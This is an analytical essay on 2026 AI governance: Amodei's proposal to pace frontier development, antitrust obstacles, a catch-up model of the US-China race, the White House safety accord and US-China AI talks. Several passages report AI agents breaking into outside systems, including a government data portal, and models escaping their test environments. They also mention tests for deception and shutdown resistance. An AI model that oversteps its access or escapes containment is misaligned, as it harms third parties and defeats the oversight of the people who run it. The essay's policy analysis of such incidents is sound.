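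He wanted to use the time to make models safer, and thought that "even an extra year or two" before they reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Pacing, as he uses the term, means that companies would continue training but take long enough to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

His plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside specialists who would work inside each company with access like an employee's. They would check the training process as well as the finished model, and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with government support, on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, the United States and its allies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

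Evaluators would make a pledge to slow down easier to keep, though they would not slow anyone down by themselves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a secret lead can make cheating worthwhile, and evaluators could warn of such a lead months before a release revealed it.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess their risks, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and govern the overall pace of frontier development. Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators. He still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing in part that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

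### Why companies need the government to agree

OpenAI decided on its pauses alone, so they did not raise the antitrust problem that the companies' standards authority would face. That problem would arise if OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that neither would release a much better model before the spring.

Good intentions might not protect AI companies from antitrust law. An American engineering society once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that justified a joint slowdown by the risk of catastrophe would face the same objection.

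*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* reports that staff at frontier companies worry that working with competitors, even on safety, could bring antitrust scrutiny in several countries. It cites a request from Anthropic for official guidance on what is allowed. Guidance would help with shared tests or incident reports, but it would not prevent customers or state governments from suing over an agreement to limit the pace of development.

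According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Amodei therefore asks for an antitrust waiver. Congress could instead impose the limit itself, so the companies would not need an agreement. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Amodei calls this the most effective method because it also covers companies that would refuse to cooperate. Arranging a slowdown privately would be legally risky for competitors, but they may lobby for such a law together because the Supreme Court has protected joint petitions to the government since 1961.

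### Slowing down while staying ahead

Amodei says coordinated pacing would not sacrifice America's lead. He would protect that lead by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, securing models better against theft, and acting against unauthorised distillation, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic had already warned that Chinese companies could overtake American ones if the US government left gaps in its controls on computing power.

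The New Indian Express objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Whether the country can do both depends mostly on how much China learns from American work.

Suppose critical capabilities are two years away at full speed, and American companies take three years instead, adding the year that Amodei wants. They would be moving at two-thirds of their normal pace. A Chinese competitor that started six months behind and did all its own research would gain a third of a month every month and catch up after 18 months, halfway through the slowdown.

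In Gan's simple model, where diffusion at first supplies 80% of the follower's progress, the result is different. The follower gains 0.2 units a month from its own research and 0.133 for each unit of the gap G, which settles where:

0.2 + 0.133G = 0.667, so G = 3.5

The American lead shrinks from six months of full-speed progress to 3.5 months. If better security also halved diffusion, the lead would settle at seven months, slightly more than at the start. Amodei's combination can therefore work if China depends heavily on copying, but not if Chinese developers are mostly keeping up on their own. Nobody has measured which is true.

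The essay *America First* asks whether the United States could slow down alone, on the grounds that no other country can build a frontier model. With a six-month lead, slowing down alone for a year or two would be risky, unless the lead depends on diffusion.

Amodei's plan for China has four levels, according to The New Indian Express, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Its speed limit on AI self-improvement is modelled on the SALT agreements of the 1970s, which capped American and Soviet missiles. The newspaper's columnist objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them.

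Roussel and colleagues use the term "Subversion" for the case where the leader pauses and the follower races. The columnist also uses it to argue that China would stop only if it came to fear catastrophe more, not because it ran short of chips. That seems right about what China wants. But in the same model, a leader with a bigger advantage is more willing to pause, so chip controls could make Washington more willing to slow down and Beijing less willing to join.

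Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts more than he demonstrates about a Chinese lead. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. If it would not, the United States could safely slow down more than Amodei allows.

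### The replies

Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. The blogger Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also expressed support. None of these replies included a promise to train more slowly. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay appeared.

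Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together. ETV Bharat reports that he cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Such a delay shows that a developer can hold back a risky product on its own, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but it does not address Amodei's worry that everyone may be moving too fast for safety research to keep up.

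Critics outside the industry asked who would benefit from a slowdown. The American Conservative predicts that heavy rules would protect Anthropic from start-ups, and questions the evaluators' independence. It reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years for evaluation, and that METR takes no money from AI companies but has received some from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition is dangerous, but objects to letting the leading company help set the pace of development just as it prepares to sell shares. A legal limit enforced by a public agency would answer much of this criticism, while a private agreement would strengthen it.

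Trump refused. The New Indian Express reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Its columnist responds by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. The refusal blocks both a treaty with China and an agreement among American companies to limit how fast they develop AI, since the companies need Washington's help before they can safely make one.

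Chinese commentators saw the plan as a way to hold China back. The *Global Times*, which Alberto quotes, called it an attempt to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper is state-run, but the analyst Poe Zhao also expects Beijing to see Amodei's chip controls partly this way. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, nevertheless saw signs that Beijing might be willing to talk about the risk of losing control of AI. It urged the two governments to start discussing how to moderate the speed of development, without expecting a treaty.

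## The White House accord and the US–China dialogue

Trump would not slow the industry down, but he signed an agreement with it on safety audits. On 29 September 2026, 17 days after calling for a coordinated slowdown, Amodei and five other executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the others were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump uses "super intelligence", or SI, as a new name for all AI, so the accord is not limited to machines that surpass people.

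The text takes up one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it, including the four layers of controls that each company promises to set up:

| Layer | What the company promises |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, and to keep them from hacking other systems |
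| Internal team | To check that the controls work and fix any problems |
| External auditor or evaluator | To have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work as intended |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and make sure the company fixes what is wrong |

The accord sets no penalties, does not limit how fast companies can train models, and does not require them to wait for the auditor before a release.

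The controls apply during training, whereas the government's 30-day review begins when a model is nearly finished. The timing matters because several accidents before the accord happened during testing. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering outside systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed models that got beyond their test environments.

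Biden obtained voluntary safety promises from AI companies in July and September 2023, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) points out. Those promises included testing models before release, which the accord's four layers do not require. But they did not include an outside auditor for each company's controls or a board committee to read the auditor's reports.

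### Deadlines for December and January

On 3 December, officials met the six companies and agreed on dates, which the White House announced in a statement on X. CNA and Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) report these commitments:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls, including for cybersecurity and biosecurity |
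| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the minimum standards exist. Standards for the audits are also missing, and Folha de Pernambuco reports only that the companies stressed the importance of developing them. It is unclear whether all six companies will share the same "minimum internal standards" or each will have its own. None of the dates is tied to a model's release, so a company could release a model the day before its standards are due.

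The officials came from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of agency heads and senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They have 120 days to consult companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, then report on AI's risks and opportunities. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the deadline for the companies' standards.

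Crowell & Moring quotes Trump as saying the group is meant to ensure "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". None of the group's four leaders is from the Commerce Department, although the department includes CAISI and has imposed the only binding restriction on an American model so far.

### Why Trump accepted audits

In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump told reporters that the firms should police themselves. An audit fits this approach because it checks a company's work without giving an official the power to stop it. The race argument also has little force here because the accord doesn't make anyone wait, so it gives Chinese developers no time to catch up.

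Zuckerberg's reaction supports this explanation. He had reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, yet he publicly called the accord "a significant positive step". The main difference between the two plans is that a regulator could have held back one of Meta's models, while the accord leaves that decision to Meta.

The White House also needed to respond to public alarm. The companies had just disclosed a series of break-ins by their own agents, several states had passed safety laws, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. The White House could reach an agreement with the companies without a vote in Congress.

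But officials who simply disliked regulation would have made the same choice without a Chinese rival, so the accord is weak evidence of how much fear of China influences policy. It does show that the administration will accept safety measures that cause no delay. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, though the accord sets no date.

### Whether the accord creates a standards body

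In the accord, the companies agreed to meet regularly to write the standards, and in December they chose to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group. If the Forum publishes common rules for controls and audits, it will be a standards body in the loose sense that it sets practices for AI models. It would not be a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, because no government agency would approve its rules and no developer would have to join.

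The companies take a legal risk by meeting to write standards, because the accord does not exempt them from antitrust law. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

Each company hires its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. The auditor only has to judge whether the controls work as intended. Suppose a company builds an alarm that goes off when an agent contacts more than 1,000 outside computers. If the alarm works as intended, the company would pass the audit, even though an agent could break into a single government server without setting it off. Only a common minimum standard would show that the alarm was badly designed.

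If a company fails its audit, the report goes to its own board committee, which is supposed to make sure the problem is fixed. The text does not require the company to tell the government or the public. A company that broke its word could lose the government's goodwill and would look bad, but Trump conceded that no court will enforce the accord when he called it "morally binding."

Other laws might still give the promises some force. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it could bring a case against a developer that falsely claimed to have passed an audit. Under California's SB 53, a company that wrote the accord's controls into its published safety framework would be legally required to keep them. But neither route would make a company adopt strong controls or slow its research, and in Gan's model the accord wouldn't do so either.

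### What Washington and Beijing say they agreed

The talks with China began in the same month as the accord. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng finished a round of trade negotiations at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. Their teams had also discussed AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes these discussions as "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges". Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI safety incidents. Caixin's *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026) reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said American export controls on chips were not on the agenda.

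Trump and Xi approved the plan at their Washington summit a few days later. The two governments' accounts are similar, apart from the name:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Incidents | A direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Purpose of the talks | To guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
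| Next meeting | By November | In November |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry used "AI" in its own statement.

Neither side has explained how the channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu asking whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, a break-in by an AI agent or a market crash.

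Chinese commentary was more specific about what should come next. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, explains that the September talks were too short for details. It suggests that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen to a country that fails to report one. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the account that Washington might move slowly and that his state could try out cooperation first.

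In a speech on 10 November, reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said that the two sides also expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Bessent also said that the countries should have no illusions about their differences. The Chinese summary of his and Greer's 6 November video call with He, published in Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), covered trade and included a complaint about new American restrictions, but did not mention AI.

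### The November meeting

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military action by itself. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. In Xinhua's broader and vaguer version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Nobody has defined a major military action or explained how either government would check on the other.

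It is unclear whether the officials' own dialogue took place. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported on 21 November that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but no account of a meeting on that date had appeared by early December. The officials may have met without announcing it or postponed the talks. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen continued the discussion but did not settle what counts as an incident or how to share testing methods.

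### Who could test models on each side

Abiri, the legal scholar who criticised the "Regulation Sacrifice", argued in Caixin on 24 November that the dialogue should turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. Both countries already examine some models before release, so they would have something to compare. But they have divided the work very differently:

| Task | United States | China |
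|---|---|---|
| Leading the dialogue | Treasury | Vice Premier He Lifeng |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | CAISI, with the NSA deciding which models need a review | State-backed laboratories and research academies |
| Writing technical standards | NIST, and now the companies | TC260 |
| Holding back a public release | No routine power, though the Commerce Department has used export controls | CAC, for public services in mainland China |
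| Stopping a training run | No agency has clear authority | No approval needed |

If Bessent and He agreed on a test of whether a model resists being shut down, CAISI could run it but could not require American companies to pass it. The CAC could make passing a condition of approval, but its testers mostly look for forbidden content and might not be able to run the test. Neither Bessent nor He runs either agency.

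The two countries also have unequal access to each other's models. CAISI can test Chinese open-weight models without permission, but Chinese testers cannot do the same with Claude or GPT-6 Astra. Beijing would therefore learn more than Washington from an exchange of test results, unless the exchange also covered unreleased Chinese models.

Some tests would be difficult to share. A good test of cyber capabilities contains realistic attacks, so an American agency that handed it over would reveal which weaknesses it knew about. Tests for whether a model deceives its evaluators or escapes from a closed environment reveal less. These tests would be a reasonable place to start, since TC260's new framework lists the same behaviours as dangers.

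### Rival plans for an international body

An international organisation could run tests that neither country would trust the other to run. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which would probably be based in Shanghai. China presents it mainly as a way to give developing countries a share in AI and a voice in the rules. By July 2026 China was setting it up, but the plan emphasises access to AI more than testing frontier models.

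OpenAI has proposed a US-led body that China would join. It could draw on CAISI and the companies with the most capable models, so it would probably know more about frontier risks than a body based in Shanghai. However, China wants the United Nations to lead. To join, it would have to accept standards written under American leadership while the United States restricted China's supply of chips.

Trump is an obstacle to both plans. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, but did not say which ones. For now, the bilateral dialogue is easier for him to accept because it creates no organisation with powers over American companies.

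### Cooperation without slowing down

The best argument for the dialogue is that it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. OpenAI's agents hacked into several websites in 2026, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, cited in The Straits Times, asks how Washington would convince Beijing that a similar break-in at a Chinese power company or ministry was not a deliberate attack. A warning could help, as could exchanging methods for testing whether agents stay within their limits, and neither would delay any model.

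Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, believes Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve such talks. If Chan is right, a Chinese breakthrough could make Washington less cooperative, even on measures that require no concessions. He also thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

A warning channel is only useful if the government hears about an incident in time. Under the accord, a company reports problems to its own board, and SB 53 usually allows it 15 days to tell California. An American agent could therefore be inside a Chinese network for two weeks before anyone in Washington knew enough to call Beijing. The government might also hesitate to call, because a useful warning would describe the model, what it could do and how it had escaped. Mandatory reporting to a federal agency would solve the delay, but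 the government would still have that reason to hesitate.

Military restraint is harder to verify than an incident report. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He supports clear limits because commanders under pressure may come to rely on AI recommendations. But each side has a reason to shorten the human's part in the decision, and an outsider could not easily tell whether a commander had weighed a recommendation or simply approved it.

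The rivalry over chips continued throughout the talks. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so Bessent's department was restricting China's computing power while he led the safety talks. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent argues that keeping the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

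The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new limits, which suggests that the two governments can keep competition and safety separate, at least for a while. That will be harder if the talks move from warnings to the speed of development, because Beijing would have little reason to discuss slowing down with a government that refused to discuss chips.
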